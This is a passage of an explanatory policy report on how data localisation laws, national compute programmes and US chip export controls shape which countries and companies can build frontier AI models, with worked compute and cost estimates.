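# How data localisation, national compute programmes and export controls shape who can build frontier AI

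## What it takes to build a frontier model, and where the means are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build these models. The best known are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Most other countries use what these companies sell or publish. Many governments want to change that, while the United States wants to keep some of the means of building frontier models from its rivals, above all China. Whether these efforts succeed depends on what inputs a frontier model needs, what they cost, and who already has them.

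### The inputs

The main equipment is the accelerator, a chip, such as an Nvidia GPU, built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's hardware and spending. Developers wire tens or hundreds of thousands of them together on one site. The resulting computing power is called compute. Analysts often state it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would perform as many operations per second.

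These chips need electricity, and the wait for it matters more than the price. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In the United States, a year's delay cost the data centre about $550 million over its life, while a doubling of electricity prices cost $441 million. They estimate that a major project takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. They worked mainly from public data and call their conclusions tentative, so the order of the countries is more reliable than the exact number of months.

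World spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but capital is not obviously scarce for the leading labs. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. However, Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion by May 2026, and a ministry or start-up has no comparable income to borrow against.

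According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), researchers devise experiments and compute runs them, and neither is much use without the other. The remaining input is data, such as text, code and images. Developers split it into tokens, which are fragments of about a word or less.

Developers use compute for training, fine-tuning and inference. Training uses data to set a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a language, field or task, and it takes much less compute. Inference means running a trained model to answer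 requests or carry out tasks. The difference matters for policy because a country can host a great deal of inference, or fine-tune a good local version of somebody else's model, without being able to train a frontier model itself.

### Counting the operations

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights. Many large models use only some of their weights to process each token, and only these "active" parameters add to the computation. For every token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per active parameter.

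Training a small model with 10 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²², operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a well-run job might get 40 percent of that, so a thousand of these chips would finish in under two days. Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens would take a thousandth as many operations. Training a large model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take just under 10²⁶.

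The rule covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning adds more operations because the model has to produce many attempts at each problem. Inference needs only the prediction step, about two operations per active parameter per token, but a popular service runs that step continuously for many users.

### The price of entry

The best reference point for the price of a whole cluster is Colossus, which the American developer xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in March 2025 Colossus held 200,000 chips, drew about 300 megawatts and had cost $7 billion in hardware. At that price of $35,000 a chip, 100,000 chips of the same kind would cost about $3.5 billion. At the same cost per watt, the hardware for a one-gigawatt site would cost about $23 billion. Both figures extrapolate from a single cluster with an older generation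 of chips, and they exclude land, buildings and power supply. However, the paper's projection for the leading site of 2030 (2 million chips, 9 gigawatts, $200 billion) implies almost the same price per gigawatt.

Chip counts are a poor measure of a data centre's size, because newer chips do more computation and draw more power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that by December 2025 OpenAI was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips at Abilene, Texas, on more than 200 megawatts. In November 2026 Epoch AI named Colossus 2, Colossus's sister site, as the largest AI data centre in the world. Its owner, by then part of the rocket company SpaceX, was aiming for computing power there equivalent to about 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips.

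Developers can also rent compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

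The cost of building a leading cluster therefore rises while a newcomer is still raising the money. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading clusters grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts yearly growth in the cost of the leading edge at between 2-fold and 3.5-fold. Slow construction leaves a newcomer further behind. Suppose a German project was approved with a budget equal to that of the world's leading cluster at the time, and then took the 42 months that the Carnegie model allows. If costs kept growing 1.9-fold a year, the project would open with about a ninth of the budget of the cluster then in the lead.

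### Where the compute is

Woodward and Rogoyski also repeat the often-cited figure that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. They cite the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but the number comes from the 2025 dataset of Pilz and colleagues.

That dataset draws on public information from company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers, existing databases and web searches. It covers about 500 AI supercomputers that operated between 2019 and early 2025. When each started up, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The United States had about 75 percent of the systems' combined theoretical peak performance, and China 15 percent.

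The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues think the distribution is broadly representative, but they acknowledge that reporting is uneven across companies and types of hardware and that Chinese owners may have become more secretive. The dataset also records where machines are located rather than who uses them. The team points out that many serve customers abroad through the cloud, so these data do not establish that a country controls the capacity it hosts.

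A newer count from Epoch AI uses customs records to track chips from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged, the step that joins the finished silicon to its memory and housing. This method can count chips whether or not anyone announces a data centre. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from October 2026, says that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the performance, because it relies more on weaker chips and has to work within export controls. Together the two countries account for 82 to 88 percent, depending on which American figure is used. The older figure of 90 percent is therefore a little high, and it doesn't show the more important change, the growing American share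 of new compute. Smuggled chips would distort this count, since customs records show only a declared destination.

The largest sites are even more unevenly distributed. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI's list for July 2026 had more than 60 very large AI data centres, running or under construction, and that three of them were in China. The listed sites were together equivalent to about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, so most capacity is at smaller sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at under 5 percent.

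National shares also don't show how few owners there are. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of computing performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent by 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Yet the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, to open-weight models, whose published weights anyone with enough hardware can run, and to other uses such as ranking posts and advertisements.

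In principle, that leaves plenty of compute to rent for a middle power, a state with economic or technical weight but no frontier developer of its own. But the share left for others is shrinking. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's stock is growing about 3.3-fold a year. GPU rental prices rose by around 30 percent in the early months of 2026. In Epoch AI's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than everyone else, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years.

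### Reaching last year's level and staying at the frontier

Some of the best evidence that compute does not decide everything comes from Anthropic, which has a great deal of it. In December 2026 Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms.

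The 2025 version of Colossus, running at 40 percent of its peak performance, would complete 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would need nine or ten months. Its hardware would cost perhaps $350 million, which several governments could afford.

However, they would not get a frontier Claude model for the money. The figure describes what Anthropic needs with its own methods, and the company believes that it trains more efficiently than its peers. The figure also covers most, but not all, of the year's models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) passes on a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the wording allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

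Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives as examples the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering). Part of the effect shows up in prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75 percent score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with a newer OpenAI model.

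This is the cost of running models, and it does not show that training has become cheaper at the same rate. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) also found a slower fall in running costs, using an index of more than 21,000 posted prices adjusted for model quality. Prices fell by only about half each year, and the price of a completed task had stopped falling altogether because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Buyers can therefore get answers of last year's quality for far less, but may save nothing if they want the best available agent to complete a task.

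Latecomers need less compute over time to match a given model, but the frontier advances in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less. The evidence on training is much thinner. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed to reach a given level about threefold. If the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10²⁶, but would need more to match the version that has since replaced it. These training figures are guesswork.

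Keeping up takes compute of another kind, for the experiments that produce better algorithms in the first place. Tadepalli borrows a simple model of this from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model of research progress, a laboratory with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute progresses at about 35 percent of the leader's pace. To match that pace through staff alone, it would need between six and seven times as many researchers. The exponents are a modelling choice and could easily be wrong, but the handicap is real. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Experiments and inference also need chips, which helps to explain how Anthropic can spend nearly $10 billion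 a quarter while most of its models take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Having a lot of compute does not guarantee a frontier model either. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, though much of Meta's ran recommender systems, and in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. xAI built one of the world's largest clusters and then leased it to a competitor. For a government, this suggests that a modest cluster and good engineers are probably enough to match the frontier of a year or two ago, but that staying at the frontier takes both a large and growing supply of chips and people who know how to use them.

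Governments influence these inputs in three main ways. Data localisation laws require companies to store or process certain data inside a country, or restrict sending it abroad. Public compute programmes pay for domestic data centres, chips and models, often under the name "sovereign AI". Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. The listed items include advanced chips and, in one recent case, AI models.

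## What data localisation laws require, and which stages of AI development they reach

Economists disagree about what counts as data localisation. The OECD paper *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023) defines it narrowly as an explicit requirement to store or process data inside the country. Other researchers also count restrictions on sending data abroad, since a company that cannot easily export data tends to keep it at home. The wider definition suits AI better, because a developer mainly needs to know whether it can move the data to where its chips are.

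### The types of rule

| Type | What the law requires | Example | What can leave the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy | Keep a copy of the data in the country | Swedish accounting records, for seven years | Everything, as long as a copy stays |
| Local storage only | Keep the only lasting copy in the country | Indian payment data | Data in processing, but no stored copy |
| Local processing | Store the data and do all computing on them in the country | Kazakh personal data, since 2016 | Nothing, apart from any exceptions |
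| Conditional transfer | Meet set conditions before sending data abroad | Personal data under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR | Whatever meets the conditions |

The Kazakh example comes from a 2026 OECD review of digital trade rules. A complete ban on transferring data abroad in effect requires local processing, even if the law never mentions processing, because the data cannot leave the country to be processed elsewhere.

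Many laws fall between these types. Australia requires its electronic health records to stay in the country, but lets the system's operator take records abroad once they contain no personal or identifying information. If the operator agreed, a foreign AI developer could in principle train on records stripped in this way. Some governments let data be stored anywhere as long as officials can see it. Denmark dropped its storage rule for company accounts in 2015 and now requires only that the authorities can access them from Denmark.

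Del Giovane and colleagues found 96 explicit localisation measures in 40 countries in early 2023, about half of them introduced after 2015. More than two-thirds also barred the data from leaving the country. Measures with this ban made up 91 percent of the total in non-OECD countries and 35 percent in OECD countries.

*Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) is the widest count and covers the rules of 146 countries in 2023. It lists 106 transfer bans and local processing requirements, 44 local storage requirements, 18 requirements to use or build data centres or servers in the country, and 141 conditional transfer regimes, many of which resemble the GDPR. Only 15 countries did not regulate transfers.

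These totals depend heavily on definitions. The American think tank ITIF (2021), which opposes localisation, had already counted 144 measures in 62 countries, up from 67 in 35 countries four years earlier. A simple count also gives a rule on gambling records the same weight as a rule on all personal data. The trend is clearer than the total. According to the OECD, 44 countries introduced or substantially changed their rules on cross-border data between 2014 and 2025.

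Governments usually justify these laws on grounds of privacy, cybersecurity, national security or regulators' need to inspect tax, bank and telecoms records. Some also hope to help domestic technology companies. Del Giovane and colleagues warn that the stated reason may not be the real one, and that a government may, for example, cite security when it wants to protect local cloud companies from competition.

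AI has strengthened the industrial motive for data localisation. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, lists valuable local data among the assets a country could use to bargain for access to foreign AI. It also warns that this leverage may work only once, because providers would then look elsewhere.

### Which stages the laws reach

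The published inventories of data localisation laws do not record whether a law covers AI training. To judge which stages of development a law reaches, one has to compare the data it applies to with the data used at each stage.

Pretraining draws largely on text and code that anyone can download, and copies of public web pages are already stored on servers around the world. In the OECD inventory, the largest categories of localised data are personal data (14 percent of measures), business records and financial data (13 percent each), public sector data (12 percent) and telecoms data (11 percent). A developer in California can pretrain a model without a Swedish company's accounts or a Kazakh bank's customer files.

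Privacy laws can still apply to public text, because it contains a great deal of personal data. Türkiye requires social networks with more than a million daily users there to store Turkish users' data in the country, and social media posts are useful pretraining material. However, a duty to store data locally does not by itself stop a copy from leaving. A closed national archive could also matter a lot for a language with little text online, but it would matter much less for a frontier model, because an archive of 10 billion tokens would supply 0.025 percent of a training run on 40 trillion. This evidence suggests that localisation rarely restricts pretraining, though a broad enough law on personal data could.

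A developer fine-tuning a model to read hospital notes, assess loans or answer questions about benefit claims needs the health, finance and government records that localisation laws most often cover. If those records cannot leave the country, the developer has to fine-tune the model there.

This takes little computing power. A single server with eight H100 chips could fine-tune the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 1 billion tokens in a little over five hours. A hospital can do this itself with an open-weight model. The owner of a closed model would have to place its weights in a local data centre, and may prefer to give up the customer. Federated learning is another way round a transfer ban. It trains a shared model across several organisations without moving their raw data, although the law may still restrict what the model reveals about those data.

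Inference also uses protected data, because users put it into their requests. When a doctor pastes a patient's record into a chatbot, a local processing law requires the model that processes it to run inside the country. A local copy law lets a data centre abroad produce the answer, as long as the hospital keeps a copy of the record in the country. Only the stricter rules therefore create a direct need for local accelerators.

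That need can be modest. Suppose 100,000 health workers each use 20,000 tokens a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters. At two operations per active parameter per token, serving them takes 4 × 10²⁰ operations a day, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ per second. If the chips achieve a tenth of their peak on this work, 46 H100s could handle the average load, and perhaps a few hundred could handle the busiest hours. AI agents might use a hundred times as many tokens and need thousands of chips, compared with the 200,000 in the Colossus cluster in early 2025.

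### Does localisation bring training with it?

A strict law on where data can be processed gives companies a reason to put inference capacity in a country, but it does little to bring frontier training there. Pretraining does not need most of the data that the law keeps in the country, and a developer can train wherever it gets power and chips soonest, then send the finished weights to a local data centre.

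The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, describes the same division. It forecasts that demand for inference will grow much faster than demand for training and will pull computing towards users and sensitive data, partly because some data cannot move freely. Frontier training increasingly runs on the largest systems. The paper does not isolate the effect of localisation laws, so it supports the idea that they draw computing towards data but does not show how much capacity they have moved.

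Ferracane and colleagues found that the countries with the most restrictions on data transfers in 2023 were China (18), Indonesia (11), Saudi Arabia (nine), India (eight), and South Korea and Turkey (seven each). Of these, only China has developers near the frontier, and it also has a huge home market, many engineers and heavy state support. The United States took the lead without a general localisation law. A comparison of six countries cannot establish cause, but this one offers no evidence that strict data rules produce frontier developers.

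Even the gain in inference capacity is uncertain. Localisation can raise demand for domestic computing but reduce how much computing companies buy in total, because they must replace foreign capacity with more expensive local capacity. Where the price difference is large, some will give up the service instead.

Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, argues that local infrastructure does not necessarily create domestic value or a home-grown digital industry unless other policies, such as competition law, change who captures the value in digital markets. For example, a foreign cloud company can comply with a localisation law by renting a building and importing its own servers, and still send the profits home.

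### What it costs

Most of the direct evidence on cost comes from a questionnaire that the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ran in May and June 2022. It drew 85 full responses from companies in 32 economies. On average, they expected a local storage rule to raise their data management costs by 16 percent, or by 55 percent if combined with a ban on transfers.

The higher figure is less reliable than it looks. Del Giovane and colleagues say in a footnote that they assigned a 500 percent cost increase to companies that said they would stop operating. About 8 percent of respondents said that a strict rule would keep them out of some markets. If these are the same companies, the assumption accounts for around 40 of the 55 percentage points. About 30 percent of respondents did not know what localisation would cost them. Companies also have an interest in reporting high costs for rules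 they dislike.

The OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) fed the survey answers, together with statistical estimates of trade costs, into a model of the world economy. In the model, localisation forces companies to spend more on domestic data services, and bans on data flows also make exporting more expensive. The study then compared several hypothetical policies:

| If all economies... | Change in world GDP | Change in world exports |
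|---|---|---|
| removed their localisation rules | +0.18% | +0.26% |
| required local storage but allowed transfers | close to zero | close to zero |
| required local storage and banned transfers in finance, telecoms and IT services | about −0.5% | almost −1% |
| did the same in every sector | about −4.5% | about −8.5% |

The report estimates that storage rules alone would reduce GDP by less than 0.1 percent. Andrenelli, Bekkers and colleagues (2026), presenting the same study, show a rise of 0.04 percent, so the direction of the effect is unclear. The OECD and WTO warn that the scenarios are hypothetical and do not measure today's laws precisely. The model also uses economic data from 2017, before companies bought generative AI services. It is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting losses, and it shows that banning transfers can cost a great deal, while requiring a copy to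 be kept at home costs little.

Other studies use records of what companies did. *Do Data Policy Restrictions Impact the Productivity Performance of Firms and Industries?* compares developed countries and finds that stricter data policies reduce the productivity of companies in sectors that rely on electronic data. According to MIT Sloan, researchers who compared European companies with similar American ones estimated that the GDPR raised the average cost of data by 20 percent. But the GDPR does much more than regulate transfers, so localisation cannot account for the whole increase.

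Smaller companies probably suffer more, because a second set of servers, security checks and legal advice costs them a larger share of their revenue. MIT Sloan cites surveys that put the cost of complying with the GDPR at $1.7 million for small and midsize companies. Payment companies told Del Giovane and colleagues that they might respond to localisation by passing on the costs, offering fewer services or leaving small markets. Their paper also reports higher costs and fewer services in cloud computing, with small and midsize customers affected most. The interviews covered only 11 companies, most of them headquartered in G7 countries, and produced no separate cost estimate for small ones.

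For an AI start-up, lost customers may matter more than the cost of servers. The OECD and WTO cite a 2023 paper in which Sun and Trefler found that adopting AI increased the number of foreign users tenfold, but that strong restrictions on data flows in the users' country halved the effect. A large company can build a data centre in each important market, while a start-up may have to choose one or two.

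### Why location is not control

Many governments want data and chips at home because they expect to control what is inside their borders. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over activity on its territory, and also over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. A data centre in Nairobi run by an American company can therefore come under both Kenyan and American law.

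The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel companies headquartered in the United States to provide data they store at home or abroad, according to the London think tank Chatham House. The test is whether the company controls the data, so moving a file from Virginia to Frankfurt does not put it out of reach. In November 2025 a Canadian government white paper warned that such foreign claims threaten Canada's sovereignty over data stored there.

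Political debate often overlooks the Act's limits. The authorities need a warrant or another legal order, and a company can challenge some orders that conflict with foreign law. The Act also covers only access to data. A government would need other powers, such as export controls, to shut down a foreign data centre or decide who may use its chips.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how much infrastructure American companies operate abroad. They searched for projects in 193 countries, using the AI search tool Perplexity and then ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. After checking the entries by hand, they had a list of 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided its cloud services, but not if it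 only supplied money or hardware.

American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their shares were 27 percent of projects and 56 percent of value. Across all projects, those operated by domestic companies made up only 11 percent of the value, and those operated by Chinese companies 5 percent.

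The missing data could change these results considerably. The team could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment value, so the American share of the sample could be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent. Many projects have no reported cost, and Chinese projects are probably under-represented. The team used a standard search question about "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, which may have favoured well-publicised deals with American cloud providers. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, so the study omits the large Gulf projects announced since then.

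Investment is also only a rough proxy for compute, because land, labour and electricity connections cost more in some countries than in others, and large buyers get discounts on chips. Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent gives the US government a possible legal claim over about 76 percent of world capacity. The exact figure is not very reliable, because it mixes a share of existing capacity with a share of announced investment. The finding that American companies run a large part of other countries' most expensive data centres is much more reliable.

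A legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on whether the company cooperates, whether the host country resists and what agreements the two governments have. But a government whose localisation law doesn't account for the operator may have less control over its data than it expected.

A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies with close ties to them, access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. It covers genetic, biometric, location, health and financial data, among other types. The rule applies to human genome data on more than 100 people and to health or financial records on more than 10,000, with a higher threshold for some basic identifiers. It bans selling such data to the listed countries, but allows some employment, investment and supplier contracts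 if the parties meet security requirements.

Unlike a typical localisation law, the rule does not generally require data to stay in the United States. It can apply to data on a server in Virginia if a Chinese-owned contractor has access to it. It can also apply to finished models. In one of the rule's examples, a chatbot can reproduce the sensitive personal data it was trained on, and selling access to the chatbot counts as selling the data. For AI, the rule therefore mainly affects models trained or fine-tuned on sensitive records, and has less effect on pretraining with public text.

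A data embassy is a facility abroad that stays under the home state's law by agreement with the host country. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep backups of important state registers in a data centre there, on premises that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. Estonia wanted the state to keep running even if an attack destroyed its computers at home.

The World Economic Forum proposes extending the idea from backups to AI infrastructure, so that a country short of power or land could run its models abroad without giving up legal authority over the data. A draft Saudi law would offer such an arrangement to foreign states. The approach could suit sensitive fine-tuning and inference that the home country's law might otherwise require to be done domestically.

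However, an agreement with the host settles only the host's claims. If an American company operates the facility, the CLOUD Act may still apply to the data, and the host can still fail to deliver electricity. The chips also involve another government, since Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose GPUs they could identify.

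## US chip controls: from country tiers to a rule on remote access

US export controls apply to those GPUs even though factories in Taiwan make most of them, because the foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with certain American software, equipment or technology. The seller may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls. A later owner may need another licence to ship the chip onward or transfer it to a different user. The AI chip controls began in 2022 with rules on where chips could go, and now also cover who owns them and who uses them over a network.

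### The first controls on China

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them. BIS said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those critical for military advantage. At first a chip needed a licence only if it both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by introducing the H800, which had much the same AI computing speed as the H100 but slower connections to other chips.

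A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed and introduced a new measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is about 15,800. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same rating. The main threshold was 4,800, far below the H800's rating.

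The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies abroad. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply these chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is the US list of more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China. The requirement applied even if the company wanted the chips for a data centre in, say, Malaysia, but it did not stop the company from renting chips that somebody else owned there.

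In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers:

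| Tier | Members | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies | No national cap, but some buyers had to certify what they would do with the chips |
| Middle | Most other countries | A cap on each country's imports, with more for approved companies |
| Bottom | Country Group D:5 and Macau | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

The standard cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, a quarter of the number of chips that Colossus held in March 2025. A government could double its cap by agreeing to American security and export rules. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards the cap.

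Middle-tier countries could host more chips than the national cap allowed, but only through data centre companies that Washington had approved. An approved company from a middle-tier country could build up the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. A company from the top tier could get a single approval to build in many countries, but could place no more than a quarter of its AI compute outside the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

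The rule already covered remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network without importing them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not transfer the chips elsewhere, even by renting out access to them. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that BIS had to receive this certificate before the first export if shipments totalled more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H200s.

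The rule also created the first export control category for AI model weights, numbered 4E091. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for companies based in the top tier. Open-weight models were exempt. A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. If Kaplan's figures are right, this one would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

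The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those willing to accept security conditions. Supporters also hoped that the caps would keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia and other chip sellers objected that the rule would limit their sales and send customers to Chinese suppliers. Allies disliked the ranking, and the European Commission objected publicly. Only ten of the 27 EU members were in the top tier, so the rule treated Poland and Portugal differently from Germany and Spain, although all four are in the EU's single market.

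Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them, arguing that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries in its middle tier.

### Separate deals and the American AI Exports Program

The administration negotiated large chip sales country by country, mainly with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, rather than replacing the tiers with another general system. This let officials set conditions for each buyer, but other governments had no published formula for how many chips they could expect.

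It also left companies unsure which older rules still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad into a different part of the regulations, and some exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed along with the tiers. A year after the announcement, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that it had stayed in force throughout. The guidance allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

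The administration's main offer to other countries is the American AI Exports Program, which opened for applications in April 2026. American companies form consortia and compete for federal support to sell foreign buyers a complete package of AI infrastructure, software and models. Like the Diffusion Rule, the programme is meant to shape other countries' AI industries, but by making American products easier to buy rather than by limiting purchases.

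The programme may not satisfy governments that want more control. The administration has argued that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology. In *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri doubt that foreign buyers will accept this definition. They propose that the programme subsidise confidential computing, which lets a customer run a model on sensitive data without exposing the data to the cloud company. They also want it to offer open-weight models and favour bids with local partners. These measures would not give buyers control over future chip supplies.

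### What Nvidia may sell to China

Policy on sales to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and a few months later it agreed to license sales. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

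BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, sets out the detailed terms. BIS previously presumed it would refuse a licence for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case for chips that rate below 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

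The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot use this route for a new chip designed for China. The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer has to screen its remote users, and the application must list any who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

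Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers in the United States. This is a loose limit. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, two and a half times as many chips as Colossus held in March 2025, though BIS could still refuse.

The easier review covers only chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence when a Chinese company wants the same chips for its own data centre in Indonesia.

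### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could avoid these terms by renting chips abroad. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore buy Nvidia chips lawfully and rent them to a Chinese developer that could not have imported them.

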